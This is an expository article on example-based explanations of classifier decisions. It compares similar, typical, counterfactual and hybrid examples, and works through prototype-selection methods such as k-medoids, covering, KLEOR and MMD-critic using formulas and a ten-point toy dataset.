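# Typical, similar and hybrid examples as explanations of a classifier's decisions

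## Two ways to explain a classifier by example

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a diagnostic program sorts chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that do not. Most classifiers learn their rule from training examples, which are cases that already have a class label. The learned rule may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make such decisions understandable to people. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) criticize the field for relying too heavily on feature importance when explaining decisions about tabular data. Feature importance scores how much each property of a case counted towards the decision. An explanation by example is simpler to look at. It shows a person the X-ray and the class the program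 gave it, together with other X-rays and their classes.

Researchers disagree about which other cases to show. Some would pick the training examples that most resemble the X-ray in question, while others would pick textbook cases of pneumonia, whatever the X-ray looks like. The two displays could give a doctor quite different impressions of the same decision.

### Cases as points in a space

To compare cases, a program needs them as numbers. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, write a classifier as a function h that takes a feature vector x, which is a list of values, and returns a predicted label ŷ. For a patient, the features might be age, weight and blood sugar; for a photograph, they might be the brightness of every pixel. With two features, each case is a point on a sheet of paper. With more features, it is a point in a space with more dimensions. The classifier divides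 this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the border between the regions is the decision boundary. The *input* (many papers say "query") is the case whose classification needs explaining, and the *predicted class* is the class that the classifier gives it.

Distance between two points can then stand in for the difference between two cases. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each feature. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that explain with real training examples, sets out the main options for which numbers to compare. One option is to compare the raw input values, which gives the distance ‖x − x′‖. Another uses a neural network, which transforms the raw values through a series of layers, and compares the numbers in the last hidden layer, ‖h₋₁(x) − h₋₁(x′)‖.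 A further option keeps the raw features but multiplies each by a weight for its importance to the network. The *feature space* is whichever of these spaces the distances are measured in.

The choice of where to measure distance is easy to overlook and has large effects. Two photographs of the same dog, one shifted slightly to the left, can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel but very close in the classifier's last hidden layer. Poché and colleagues point out that a distance between raw values describes the data, not the classifier. An input's nearest neighbours in raw space would therefore be the same for any classifier trained on the same data.

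### Similar, typical and counterfactual examples

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) give the clearest definitions in *EUCA*, a toolkit for designing explanations for people without technical training. In their notation, X is the input, S is the set of candidates, d is a distance, f is the classifier, and t is the class the example is meant to illustrate.

A **similar example** is the candidate at the smallest distance from the input:

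arg min d(Xᵢ, X), over all Xᵢ in S.

Someone selling a house would see nearby houses of about the same size and age. In practice a system often shows several neighbours, and the method is then called k-nearest-neighbour retrieval, where k is the number shown.

A **typical example** is the candidate that the classifier places in the target class with the highest probability:

arg max p(f(Xᵢ) = t), over all Xᵢ in S.

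For a prediction of diabetes, this might be a patient with high blood sugar and an abnormal haemoglobin test. The formula does not include the input X.

A **counterfactual example** is again the candidate closest to the input, but under the condition that the classifier gives it a different class:

arg min d(Xᵢ, X), over all Xᵢ in S with f(Xᵢ) = t′, where t′ ≠ t.

A person predicted to have diabetes would see someone with nearly the same features but lower blood sugar, who is predicted to be healthy. (*EUCA* maximises the probability of t′, which, on a strict reading, would favour the clearest members of the other class. Poché and colleagues use the simpler condition given here, that the prediction must differ.) If S contains only training examples, the result is the *near miss*, the closest real case from another class. If S is the whole input space, the result is an artificial case, often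 a barely altered copy of the input.

Jin and colleagues sum up the differences by comparing each example with the input:

| Type of example | Features, compared with the input | Prediction, compared with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | similar | same or different |
| Typical | similar or different | same |
| Counterfactual | similar | different |

The input affects the choice of a typical example only through its predicted class, so two patients with nothing in common except a prediction of diabetes get the same typical patient. A similar example may be one that the classifier puts in a different class from the input. Poché and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, because a neighbour that is supposed to support the decision then becomes confusing. A designer can exclude such neighbours, but then the person never learns that they were there.

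A *hybrid example* is both typical of a class and close to the input. It must have similar features to the input and the same prediction, but no row of the table requires both. Even these two conditions are not enough, because a borderline case very close to the input can meet them without being typical of any class.

### Ten points on a sheet of paper

A small dataset shows how much the definitions differ. It has six training examples of class A and four of class B, each with two features. The classifier assigns class A whenever the first feature is below 4.5 and class B otherwise, which classifies all ten training examples correctly. The second feature has no effect on its decisions. The input is (4.4, 3), which the classifier assigns to class A, with the first feature only 0.1 below the threshold.

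This rule gives only a class, but the formula for typical examples needs a probability. Suppose the classifier's probability for class A is 1 / (1 + e^(x₁ − 4.5)), where x₁ is the first feature. This probability is 0.5 at the boundary and rises towards 1 as a point moves left. For the input, it is 0.52.

| Example | Position | Distance to the input | Total distance to the rest of its class | Probability of A |
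|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0.5, 1) | 4.38 | 11.32 | 0.98 |
| A2 | (2, 1) | 3.12 | 8.46 | 0.92 |
| A3 | (1, 2) | 3.54 | 8.73 | 0.97 |
| A4 | (2, 2) | 2.60 | 7.12 | 0.92 |
| A5 | (4, 3) | 0.40 | 13.42 | 0.62 |
| A6 | (3, 2.4) | 1.52 | 8.87 | 0.82 |
| B1 | (5, 3) | 0.60 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| B2 | (6, 3) | 1.60 | 3.00 | 0.18 |
| B3 | (6, 4) | 1.89 | 3.83 | 0.18 |
| B4 | (7, 3) | 2.60 | 4.41 | 0.08 |

The nearest neighbour of the input is A5, at a distance of 0.4. A system that shows three neighbours would add B1 and A6, so the person would see two As and a B. B1 is also the near miss. An artificial counterfactual could lie much closer, at (4.5, 3), which is just across the boundary and only 0.1 from the input.

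A5 is the best similar example but, by the last two columns, the worst typical one. Of the six As, it has the largest total distance to the others and the lowest probability of being an A. When an input lies near the boundary, its nearest neighbours tend to lie there too, which makes them unlikely to be typical of their class. For an input in the middle of class A, say at (2, 1.9), the nearest neighbour would be A4, which is also the most central member of the class, so the choice between a similar and a typical example would matter much less.

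### Three meanings of "typical"

The word "typical" hides a disagreement of its own. On the ten points, three common readings of it lead to three different answers.

One reading of "typical" is "central". In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski describe whole-case prototypes as central representatives of a class, close to its other members and well apart from other classes. They also use "prototype" for a typical *part* of a case, such as a particular combination of income and debt. The simplest central representative is the *medoid*, the member with the smallest total distance to the rest of its class. It resembles an average but is always a real case, whereas the average of several patients may be a patient who could not exist. The medoid of class A is A4, with a total distance of 7.12. It lies 2.6 from the input, the same distance as B4, the farthest member of the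 other class.

The formula in *EUCA* instead measures typicality by confidence, so the typical example is the one the classifier is most sure about. That is A1, at 0.98, and any probability that rises with distance from the boundary would give the same result. But A1 is at the far edge of its class, and only A5 has a larger total distance to the other As. A1 stands out because it is far from class B, which doesn't make it similar to most As.

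The remaining reading drops the idea of a single best example. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, look for a small *set* of examples that covers the class between them. Their main data are handwritten digits from American ZIP codes, and the digits show why one example may not do. Some people write a 7 with a serif and some without, and an example of either leaves the other out. To choose a set, they draw a ball of fixed radius ε around each candidate. A good set of prototypes for a class has balls that contain as many training examples of that class as possible, contain as few examples of other classes as possible, and are few in number. They turn this into one quantity to minimise:

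(examples left uncovered) + (times a ball covers an example of the wrong class) + λ × (number of prototypes).

They usually set λ to one divided by the number of training examples, so that the number of prototypes only breaks ties between sets that cover equally well. Here λ is 0.1. With a radius of 1.45, the best set for class A is A3 and A6. The ball around A3 contains A1, A2, A3 and A4, and the ball around A6 contains A4, A5 and A6. Together they cover all of class A and none of class B, with an objective value of 0.2. The medoid alone would leave out A1 and A5, which raises the value to 2.1. The best set contains neither the medoid nor the most confident example.

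The radius has a good deal to do with this. At 2.3 a single ball around A4 takes in all six As and no B, and cover and medoid agree. The number of prototypes matters in a similar way. The k-medoids method, which Karolczak and Stefanowski describe in *Alike Parts* as the usual basis for choosing prototypes, minimises the sum of the distances from each training example to its nearest prototype:

f(P) = Σᵢ min d(xᵢ, pⱼ), where the minimum runs over all prototypes pⱼ in the set P.

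With one prototype for class A alone, the best choice is the medoid, A4. With two, the best pair no longer includes A4; it is A3 with either A5 or A6, which tie at a total of 4.70. The feature space also matters. If we measure distance by the first feature only, which is all that the classifier uses, A2 ties with A4 as the medoid. Anyone who proposes to show "the" typical example has made all of these choices, perhaps without realizing it.

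On real data the different readings agree more often than they do on ten hand-placed points, but not always. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) scored the images in four standard datasets by five measures of how well each image is represented in its dataset: the average confidence of a collection of models, the size of the smallest change to the image that alters its class, the stability of the model's output after further training on other data, the agreement among models of different sizes, and the amount of privacy-protecting noise in training under which models still classify the image correctly. The five measures correlated strongly overall, but there were exceptions. Some "shirts" in a dataset of clothing pictures looked like dresses or shorts, and these scored in the top quarter on confidence and agreement but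 in the bottom half on the other measures. Carlini and colleagues call these memorised exceptions, because the models had learned the odd cases by heart during training. Selecting typical examples from the training data by confidence is therefore risky, since a mislabelled or very unusual image can score very well.

Human judgement does not settle what counts as typical either. In the same work, fifty people looked at identical grids of nine images from one class. Agreement was 80 per cent on which image represented the class worst, but 27 per cent on which represented it best, compared with 11 per cent for random choice. People seem to have much clearer views about odd examples than about ideal ones.

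Mann (2024), in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*, discusses three other ways to look for typical members of a class: images that most strongly activate some unit of a network, artificial images that a program generates for the same purpose, and training examples that had a large effect on the model. These influential training examples are easy to confuse with similar examples. An example is influential if removing it from the training data would change the classifier's output, whether or not it resembles the input, while a similar example need only resemble the input.

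### Three positions and where they part

Supporters of similar examples believe that the known cases closest to an input best explain the decision about it. Supporters of typical examples believe that people understand a class through its clear representatives and should judge the input against them. Supporters of hybrids believe that an example should be both typical of its class and similar to the input. Similarly, one person Jin and colleagues interviewed about a diabetes predictor wanted a typical case that was also "quite similar to me".

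Of the ten points, the first camp would choose A5, the second would usually choose A4, and the third would look for something in between, such as A6. Whether any of these is a good explanation depends on what the explanation is for, and here the camps disagree on three questions.

Researchers call examples *faithful* if they reflect what the classifier computed. The classifier here ignores the second feature, which neither A5 nor A4 shows on its own. A5 and B1 together come closest to showing this, because they have the same second feature but different classes.

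Suppose the classifier labels the input an A when it is really a B. Seeing B1, which is only 0.6 away, would warn people of a possible mistake, but a display limited to A5 would hide it. A4 might also raise doubt, because the input looks little like it. But a person would have to notice the mismatch and take it as a sign of error, even though many correctly classified cases also look little like the medoid of their class.

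A4 and A5 help people understand different things about the class and the classifier. A person learns something about the border between A and B from A5 but almost nothing about where most As lie, and the reverse is true of A4.

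## The case for showing similar examples

People often defend a judgement by pointing to a comparable case. A lawyer cites an earlier ruling, and an estate agent cites the price of the house next door. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, imagine a farmer whose software predicts 23 tons of grass for the coming week. If the farmer asks why, the system could point to a week two years earlier with similar weather and fertiliser use, which yielded 22.5 tons. The farmer can check this answer without knowing anything about the software, by remembering that week and deciding whether it really was similar and whether any difference should change the forecast.

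A precedent like this is useful because its outcome is known, so it gives the farmer evidence about next week's grass as well as about the software. A textbook week would also have a known yield, but the farmer would have to allow for every difference between it and the coming week, and each difference weakens the analogy.

The argument is strongest for inputs that are unusual for their class. Suppose most 7s in a handwriting collection have no serif, but the input is a 7 with one. The most central 7 has no serif, so comparing the input with it could make a correct decision look doubtful. Another 7 with a serif would remove that doubt. Similarly, among the ten points, A5 is a much closer match for the input at (4.4, 3) than the medoid of the input's class.

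Explaining by precedent comes from *case-based reasoning*, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting the solutions of old ones. Poché and colleagues describe its usual cycle as retrieving the most similar past case, reusing its solution, revising it to fit the new problem, and retaining the result for later. Explaining a decision generally requires only the retrieval step.

### Finding the neighbours

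To retrieve neighbours with a neural network, a program runs every training example through the network and stores the numbers that one hidden layer produces. It then does the same with the input, measures the distance from the input's numbers to each stored set, and returns the k training examples with the smallest distances.

Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, built such a system for electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their network, trained on 81,123 labelled beats, sorts single heartbeats into one normal and three abnormal classes. The last hidden layer turns each beat into 32 numbers, and the program finds the 50 nearest training beats by the Euclidean distance between these numbers. A computer can easily do a search of this size. For much larger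 datasets, Poché and colleagues note that comparing the input with every training example takes too much computation, so programs need faster search methods.

The neighbours often have different labels, and Suresh and colleagues display this disagreement. A bar chart counts the labels of all 50 neighbours, and a row of coloured dots shows them in order of closeness. The user can select any stretch of the row and see those heartbeats drawn on top of each other. The prediction "normal" is better supported if 45 neighbours are normal than if 25 are. The order also matters, since ten neighbours from another class are more worrying if they are the ten closest.

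In one case, 30 of the 50 neighbours were supraventricular ectopic beats (early beats that start in the upper part of the heart) and 20 were normal. Some of the normal beats looked just like the abnormal ones, while others had a higher T-wave (one of the bumps in the recording). A doctor who sees these neighbours knows why the classification is in doubt and what to look for in the input, whereas a probability of 60 per cent would show only the degree of doubt.

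Counting labels is a rough way to connect the neighbours to the prediction. The three nearest neighbours of the input at (4.4, 3) are A5, B1 and A6. An equal vote among them gives class A 0.67, but the classifier's probability for A is 0.52. *Obtaining Example-based Explanations From Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2025) uses a stricter condition called example attribution. Each training example gets a weight, and the sum of the weights multiplied by the labels must equal the prediction. With A counted as 1 and B as 0, the weights on the As would have to sum to 0.52. This condition ties the examples to the classifier's output, but does not by itself require heavily weighted examples to resemble the input.

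Labels can also be wrong, or right for reasons that the user cannot see. The physicians who labelled the heartbeats had also seen the beats before and after each one, while the network and its users saw only a single beat. Some beats in the data therefore look almost identical but have different labels. A medical student who tried the system thought that neighbours labelled as ventricular ectopic, another kind of abnormal beat, were normal. If a system shows only one neighbour and its label is wrong, the whole explanation is wrong, whereas one wrong label among 50 neighbours hardly changes the bar chart. Combining neighbours does not help if all their labels depend on information missing from the single beats, but looking at the neighbours led some users to ask how the beats had been labelled.

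More seriously, the procedure returns k neighbours even when nothing in the training data is close. Supraventricular ectopic beats made up only 2.7 per cent of the heartbeat data, and Suresh and colleagues found too few good matches to fill the list. Users had trouble making sense of the poor matches, and it did not occur to them that the class might be rare in the data. The display gave them little help, because it ranked the neighbours without showing how far away they were. The designers had left the distances out because doctors would not know how to interpret a distance between hidden-layer values. The argument about unusual inputs therefore holds only if the training data contain something like the input. For example, a 7 with a serif may have no good precedents if only one writer in the training data uses serifs.

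### Weighting what counted towards the decision

Plain distance in a hidden layer counts all of the layer's numbers equally, but the network's final step multiplies each number by a weight, and some weights are much larger than others. Two cases can therefore be close in the hidden layer and still differ in what decides the class.

*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) addresses this with a *twin system*, a neural network paired with a nearest-neighbour program on the same dataset. The network makes the prediction, and the nearest-neighbour program finds cases to explain it, using information from the network about which features matter. For house prices, location may matter much more than floor space, so a good case should match on location first.

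Researchers had been building twins of this kind since around 2000. One early method set a feature to zero in every training example and measured how much the network's predictions changed on average. It used that average as the feature's weight in the distance for every input, even though a feature may be decisive for one input and irrelevant for another.

Kenny and Keane's own method, *COLE* (contributions oriented local explanations), compares cases by how much each feature contributed to the result. In a linear model, the contribution of feature i is

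cᵢ = xᵢ × wᵢ,

where xᵢ is the feature's value and wᵢ its weight. The program computes these contributions for the input and for every training example, and then looks for neighbours among the contributions instead of the values. In a deep network, the values are the activations of the last hidden layer, and the weights are those that connect this layer to the predicted class. The variant *COLE-HP* gets the contributions by this multiplication; HP stands for Hadamard product, the multiplication of two lists item by item.

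An example shows how this can change the neighbour. Suppose a network classifies chest X-rays, and the three activations in its last hidden layer measure how cloudy the lung is, how blurred the edge of the heart is, and how bright the film is. (Activations in real networks seldom have such clear meanings.) The weights for "pneumonia" are 2, 1 and 0.1. The network classifies the input as pneumonia, and two training X-rays, P and Q, are candidates for the explanation.

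| X-ray | Activations | Distance to the input | Contributions | Distance to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 2, 4) | – | (6, 2, 0.4) | – |
| P | (2, 2, 4) | 1 | (4, 2, 0.4) | 2 |
| Q | (3, 2, 1) | 3 | (6, 2, 0.1) | 0.3 |

P is nearer to the input if we compare activations, but Q is much nearer if we compare contributions. Q differs from the input only in brightness, which hardly affects the score for pneumonia, while P has a less cloudy lung. The scores, which are the sums of the contributions, are 8.4 for the input, 8.1 for Q and 6.4 for P.

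According to Keane and colleagues, the neighbours found in this way have the same predicted class as the input, and for similar reasons: similar features led to the classification. The predicted classes are likely to match because cases with nearly equal contributions must have nearly equal scores for the class. But if the program uses the pneumonia weights for every X-ray, a neighbour could still be predicted to belong to another class, since brightness might count heavily towards that class. This is less likely if the program computes each training example's contributions for its own predicted class.

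Kenny and Keane judged the methods by how often the nearest-neighbour program agreed with the network's predictions, and COLE did best. This agreement shows that the twins give the same answers, but they may compute them differently. Kenny and Keane say their explanations are closer to justification, which means giving evidence for an answer, than to a description of how the network reached it.

Weighting can also select neighbours that look less similar to people. A doctor comparing the three X-rays by eye might well pick P, because Q is so much darker. Unweighted distances have the same problem in a milder form. Some users of the heartbeat system could not tell why certain neighbours counted as similar. Choosing neighbours by human judgement would avoid this confusion, but the examples might have little to do with the classifier.

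### Showing which parts match

Even a good neighbour doesn't show which of its features matter. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) retells a story about a father who teaches his son what a sports car is by pointing them out from a motorway bridge. After ten minutes the boy says he understands, but when an old red Volkswagen Beetle passes, he says it is a sports car because all sports cars are red. Ross uses the story to illustrate how machines learn, but a person who looks at a classifier's neighbours also has to guess which of the features they share matter.

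One reply is to mark the parts of the neighbour that match the input. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, offer two ways to do this for images. The simpler one works with convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, whose later layers divide a picture into a grid and describe each cell by a list of numbers. The program first scores every cell of the input by its importance to the prediction and picks the highest-scoring cell. It then retrieves the 50 nearest neighbours of the whole image and searches all their cells for the one whose numbers are closest to the chosen cell:

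arg min ‖ω − C(n, i, j)‖, over all neighbours n and cells (i, j) with M(n, i, j) > max(Mₙ) / α.

Here ω is the list of numbers for the chosen cell, C(n, i, j) is the list for cell (i, j) of neighbour n, and M is the importance of a cell. The condition excludes cells that resemble the chosen cell but contributed little to the neighbour's classification. Kenny and colleagues recommend α = 5, so a matching cell must be more than a fifth as important as the neighbour's most important cell. The user sees the input and the neighbour side by side, each with a box around the matching part.

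The other method also works for networks without such a grid. It cuts each image into about 30 irregular patches, blanks out everything except one patch, enlarges that patch and runs it through the network to get its description. The rest of the search is much the same. With ten neighbours, each explanation took about 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 2 seconds for the grid method.

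Unlike a whole neighbour, the boxes can show which parts of the images the network matched. When a network classified a photograph of a zebra as "fence", the matched patches were blue background and grassy field, which suggests that it had learned to associate these with fences. When the network classified a picture of a pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", the box was around the lemons. Kenny and colleagues tested 163 people and found that boxes affected how correct people judged a wrong classification to be, but only for some ambiguous images.

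To test whether the matched regions matter, Kenny and colleagues hid such regions in the training images and trained the networks further. For a set of bird photographs, hiding the regions that the patch method selected reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for random regions. For a large collection of everyday photographs, the figures were 66 and 68 per cent. The selected regions clearly carried information about the birds, but in the everyday photographs hiding them had only a slightly larger effect than hiding random regions.

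A close match does not show that the training image influenced the network, so Kenny and colleagues go too far when they describe a matched region as the place where the network learned the feature. A box also does not fully solve the problem in the example of the boy on the bridge. A box around the bonnet of a red sports car could refer to its colour or its shape. Poché and colleagues mention a further remedy from research on networks that classify by prototypes, which is to change the hue or the shape in the image and measure how far the similarity score falls.

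### When a less similar case is more convincing

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argue in *Explanation oriented retrieval* that a case of the same class that lies between the input and the decision boundary is often a better precedent than the closest case.

*KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006) uses drink-driving to introduce the idea that the most similar example is not always the best explanation. Suppose a woman has drunk 8 units of alcohol, and a classifier predicts that she is over the legal limit for driving. The records contain two other women of the same weight who ate the same meal and drank over the same length of time. One drank 9 units, the other 6, and both were over the limit. The woman who drank 9 is the nearer neighbour, at a distance of 1 unit instead of 2, but her case is weak evidence for the prediction. If it takes 8.5 units to exceed the limit, 9 units would put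 her over it but 8 would not. The case of the woman who drank 6 units rules this out. All else being equal, drinking more does not lower blood alcohol, so if 6 units were too many, 8 must be too.

*A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning* calls this an *a fortiori* argument, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". The same case also supports an "even if" explanation, known as a semi-factual: even if she had drunk two units less, she would still have been over the limit.

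To find such cases, Doyle and colleagues replace similarity with a measure of *explanation utility*. Cummins and Bridge give the formula. A case from a different class scores zero. Any other case scores

Σ wₐ × expₐ / Σ wₐ,

where a runs over the features, wₐ is the weight of a feature, and expₐ is a curve that an expert draws for that feature and class. For alcohol and the class "over the limit", the curve is high for people who drank less than the input. It declines gently as the gap widens, so that very remote cases do not win. For people who drank more than the input, it drops. The woman who drank 6 units can therefore outscore the woman who drank 9. In a test that Cummins and Bridge report, an expert preferred the case with the highest utility to the nearest neighbour in eight out of nine comparisons. The exception was a neighbour identical to the input.

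The expert has to draw a curve for every combination of feature and class. Cummins and Bridge avoid this work by using the near miss to locate the boundary. The simplest version of their method, KLEOR, selects the training example of the input's class that is closest to the near miss. A stricter version also requires this example to be closer to the input than the near miss is. Using data on 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, they asked 30 staff and students which of two cases better convinced them of a correct prediction. When the simplest version was compared with the expert curves, 27 people chose its case, two chose the case selected with the curves, and one was undecided.

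KLEOR clearly beat the curves, but this experiment didn't compare either method with the nearest neighbour. The evidence that boundary cases convince people better than nearest neighbours comes only from the one expert and nine comparisons. The 30 people saw only correct predictions, and a case selected to be convincing could be just as convincing when the classifier is wrong.

Suppose the input to the ten-point example is at (2, 1.9), in the middle of class A. Its nearest neighbour is A4, 0.1 away. The near miss is B1, and the A closest to B1 is A5, so KLEOR selects A5, which is 2.3 from the input. A5 is a strong argument for the decision because the classifier assigns class A to everything left of 4.5, and if a point at 4 is far enough left, so is a point at 2. But A5 represents class A worse than any of the other five A points do, since it is the farthest from the others and the classifier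 assigns it the lowest confidence.

An a fortiori case and a hybrid example may both be less similar to the input than its nearest neighbour. The a fortiori case is nearer the decision boundary, so it supports the decision about this input more strongly, while the hybrid is nearer the centre of the class and gives a better idea of what the class is like.

The a fortiori argument needs features that push the result in a known direction. Everyone knows which way alcohol pushes it, but brightening a pixel does not consistently make a photograph more of a cat. Regions of a class may also have dents or gaps, as Cummins and Bridge point out, so a case that seems to lie between the input and the boundary may prove nothing about the input. Sometimes there is no suitable case, especially when the input is close to the boundary, where people most need a good argument. For the input at (4.4, 3), no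 training example lies in the narrow strip before the boundary at 4.5, and KLEOR returns A5, which is further from the boundary than the input and so gives no a fortiori support. In the Dublin data, the stricter version found no suitable case for 41 per cent of the test inputs and fell back on the nearest neighbour of the same class.

Mislabelled cases are a particular danger for KLEOR because it picks examples from the edges of a class, where such cases tend to lie. A program can first delete every training example whose neighbours mostly have another label, but Cummins and Bridge warn that this also removes correctly labelled but unusual cases, which are the precedents needed to explain an unusual input. As a milder remedy, they suggest choosing the eligible case nearest the input instead of the one nearest the boundary.

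They also acknowledge that an explanation may mislead if it hides how close the decision was, which may be dangerous in some fields. For close decisions, they propose showing a supporting case for each of the competing classes. The woman who drank 8 units might then see two people like her, one over the limit and one under it.

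## The case for showing typical examples

Each input has its own similar examples, so someone who uses them to check a thousand decisions has to look at a thousand sets. Typical examples depend only on the class, so they can be reused. A bank's auditors could study ten typical approved loan applicants and ten typical refused ones, then keep these twenty in mind for every later decision.

Karolczak and Stefanowski defend this use of typical examples in *Overlooked and Underutilized*. They want people to screen large numbers of predictions quickly and use slower methods only for those that look wrong. They start from psychological research suggesting that people recognise a category by its clear members rather than by its border. A doctor, for example, has a mental picture of a typical case of pneumonia. If the X-rays that are typical of the program's "pneumonia" class look quite different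 from that picture, the doctor has a reason to distrust the program before it classifies any patients.

Typical examples also make the contrast between classes easy to see. Among the ten points, the medoids A4 and B2 are 4.1 apart, while A5 and B1, the two nearest neighbours of the input at (4.4, 3), are 1 apart. A newcomer would get a better idea of the two classes from the medoids, but might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the second feature, because A4 and B2 differ in it.

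Karolczak and Stefanowski add a geometrical argument. Feature importance shows which axes of the feature space matter, and counterfactual examples show where the decision boundary is, but neither shows where the training data lie. Typical examples come from densely populated regions, so an input that is far from all of them may be unlike anything the classifier was trained on. Typical examples could also be more useful to a refused loan applicant. The smallest change that reverses the decision leaves the applicant just across the boundary, where a slight change in circumstances could reverse it again, so it is safer to aim to resemble a typical approved applicant.

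Typical examples may also expose bias. Karolczak and Stefanowski mention an image classifier that used car reflectors to recognise a species of bird, and imagine a model that predicts financial risk from an applicant's ID number and the time of day. An expert who saw such a combination would reject the model even if its accuracy was high. But this works only if the examples reflect the model, and Poché and colleagues note that most methods choose prototypes without using the model. If every typical approved applicant is a man over forty, the training data may be unbalanced, but the classifier might not use age or sex. Poché and colleagues describe two ways to involve the model: run it on the prototypes and look for wrong answers, or select the prototypes by distances inside the model.

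*Overlooked and Underutilized* is a position paper without an experiment, so any data behind its claims come from other studies. Some of those studies count only against feature importance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see a model's feature weights were worse at noticing its mistakes, and Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that feature importance led people to accept wrong predictions. Jeyakumar and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred examples to feature importance and understood them better, but this supports similar examples as much as typical ones. The closest support comes from Davoodi and colleagues (2023), who found that typical parts of images make classifiers easier to interpret. Karolczak and Stefanowski cite no test of bulk screening and concede that the cognitive benefits are "largely unproven" in applied, high-stress settings.

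### Medoids and covers

A k-medoids program cannot try every set of k prototypes in a large class, so it usually builds a set one example at a time and then improves it by swapping examples. For class A and k = 2, it first picks the medoid, A4, and then adds A5, the example that reduces the total distance most, to 4.88. It then tries swapping each chosen example for each unchosen one. Replacing A4 with A3 lowers the total to 4.70, and the program stops because no further swap lowers it.

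This method has two drawbacks. Users must decide how many prototypes each class gets, and the program looks at one class at a time, so it may choose a prototype that sits among examples of another class. The covering approach of Bien and Tibshirani avoids both. Finding the best possible cover is too slow for large datasets, so they prefer a *greedy* method, which makes the best available choice at each step and never takes it back. With λ again as the small charge for each prototype, the gain from making example x a prototype of a class is

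(members of the class newly covered by the ball around x) − (members of other classes in the ball) − λ.

The program adds the example with the largest gain and repeats until no gain is positive.

The way a program breaks a tie can change which examples count as typical, and how many there are. In the class A example, with a radius of 1.45 and λ = 0.1, the balls around A3 and A4 each cover four As and no Bs, so both have a gain of 3.9. If the program picks A3, it next picks A6, which adds A5 and A6 to the cover for a gain of 1.9 and completes it. If the program picks A4 instead, A1 and A5 remain uncovered. No single ball covers both, so the result has three prototypes instead of two.

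Bien and Tibshirani also tried a method that first allows fractions of a prototype and then rounds them at random to whole ones. It was slower and needed more memory than the greedy method. The greedy method also puts the prototypes in order, so a person can look at only the first few.

On the handwritten digits from ZIP codes, the first prototype was a 1 whose ball covered 986 of the 1,005 examples of that digit and only four examples of other digits. The final set contained seven 1s but 493 of the 1,194 0s, because people write 0 in more varied ways. A person can therefore learn from the number of prototypes how varied each class is, which isn't possible with k-medoids because its k is fixed.

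But the final set had 3,372 prototypes for 7,291 images, far too many for anyone to study, and all but the first 458 covered only one image each. Bien and Tibshirani had tuned the radius for accuracy. When they gave each new digit the class of its nearest prototype, 2.49 per cent of the answers were wrong, compared with 3.09 per cent when they used the whole training set. The number of prototypes depends on the data. For heart disease data, four prototypes gave an error of 13.3 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent for all 180 training examples. For spoken vowels, the method kept every training example.

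### Matching the distribution, and showing what it misses

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, choose prototypes that are distributed as much like the data as possible. Their method, *MMD-critic*, measures the difference between the two distributions by the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. This requires a *kernel*, a function k that scores how similar two cases are. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For n training examples x and m prototypes z, the squared discrepancy is

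MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term depends only on the data. The second lowers the discrepancy when prototypes are close to many training examples, and the third raises it when prototypes are close to each other. The best set therefore consists of examples from crowded regions that do not duplicate one another.

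MMD-critic is greedy too. It starts with no prototypes and at each step adds the example that leaves the smallest discrepancy. The table shows the first two steps for class A, using the kernel above.

| Candidate | Average similarity to class A | MMD² if chosen first | MMD² if added to A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| A2 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| A3 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| A4 | 0.51 | 0.38 | – |
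| A5 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A6 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

The greedy method first chooses A4, the medoid. It then chooses A1, at the far edge of the class, because the other examples on that side are too similar to A4 to add much. The best pair would have been A3 and A6, at 0.12, which is also the best cover, but the method misses it because it cannot remove A4 once chosen. Kim and colleagues prove that, for certain kernels, the greedy set scores at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible score.

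They also argue that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex set of data. People need to see *criticisms* as well, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, MMD-critic compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded the prototypes are there:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ).

A large positive value of f means the prototypes underrepresent this part of the data, and a large negative value means they overrepresent it. With A4 and A1 as prototypes, f is 0.23 for A5, −0.13 for A3, 0.12 for A6 and −0.04 for A2. The program picks A5 as the criticism because its absolute value is the largest. To choose more than one criticism, the program sums the absolute values and adds the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' kernel matrix, which keeps the criticisms different from each other. For two criticisms with similarity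 s, this term is log(1 − s²), which is close to 0 if they are unlike and drops steeply as they become identical.

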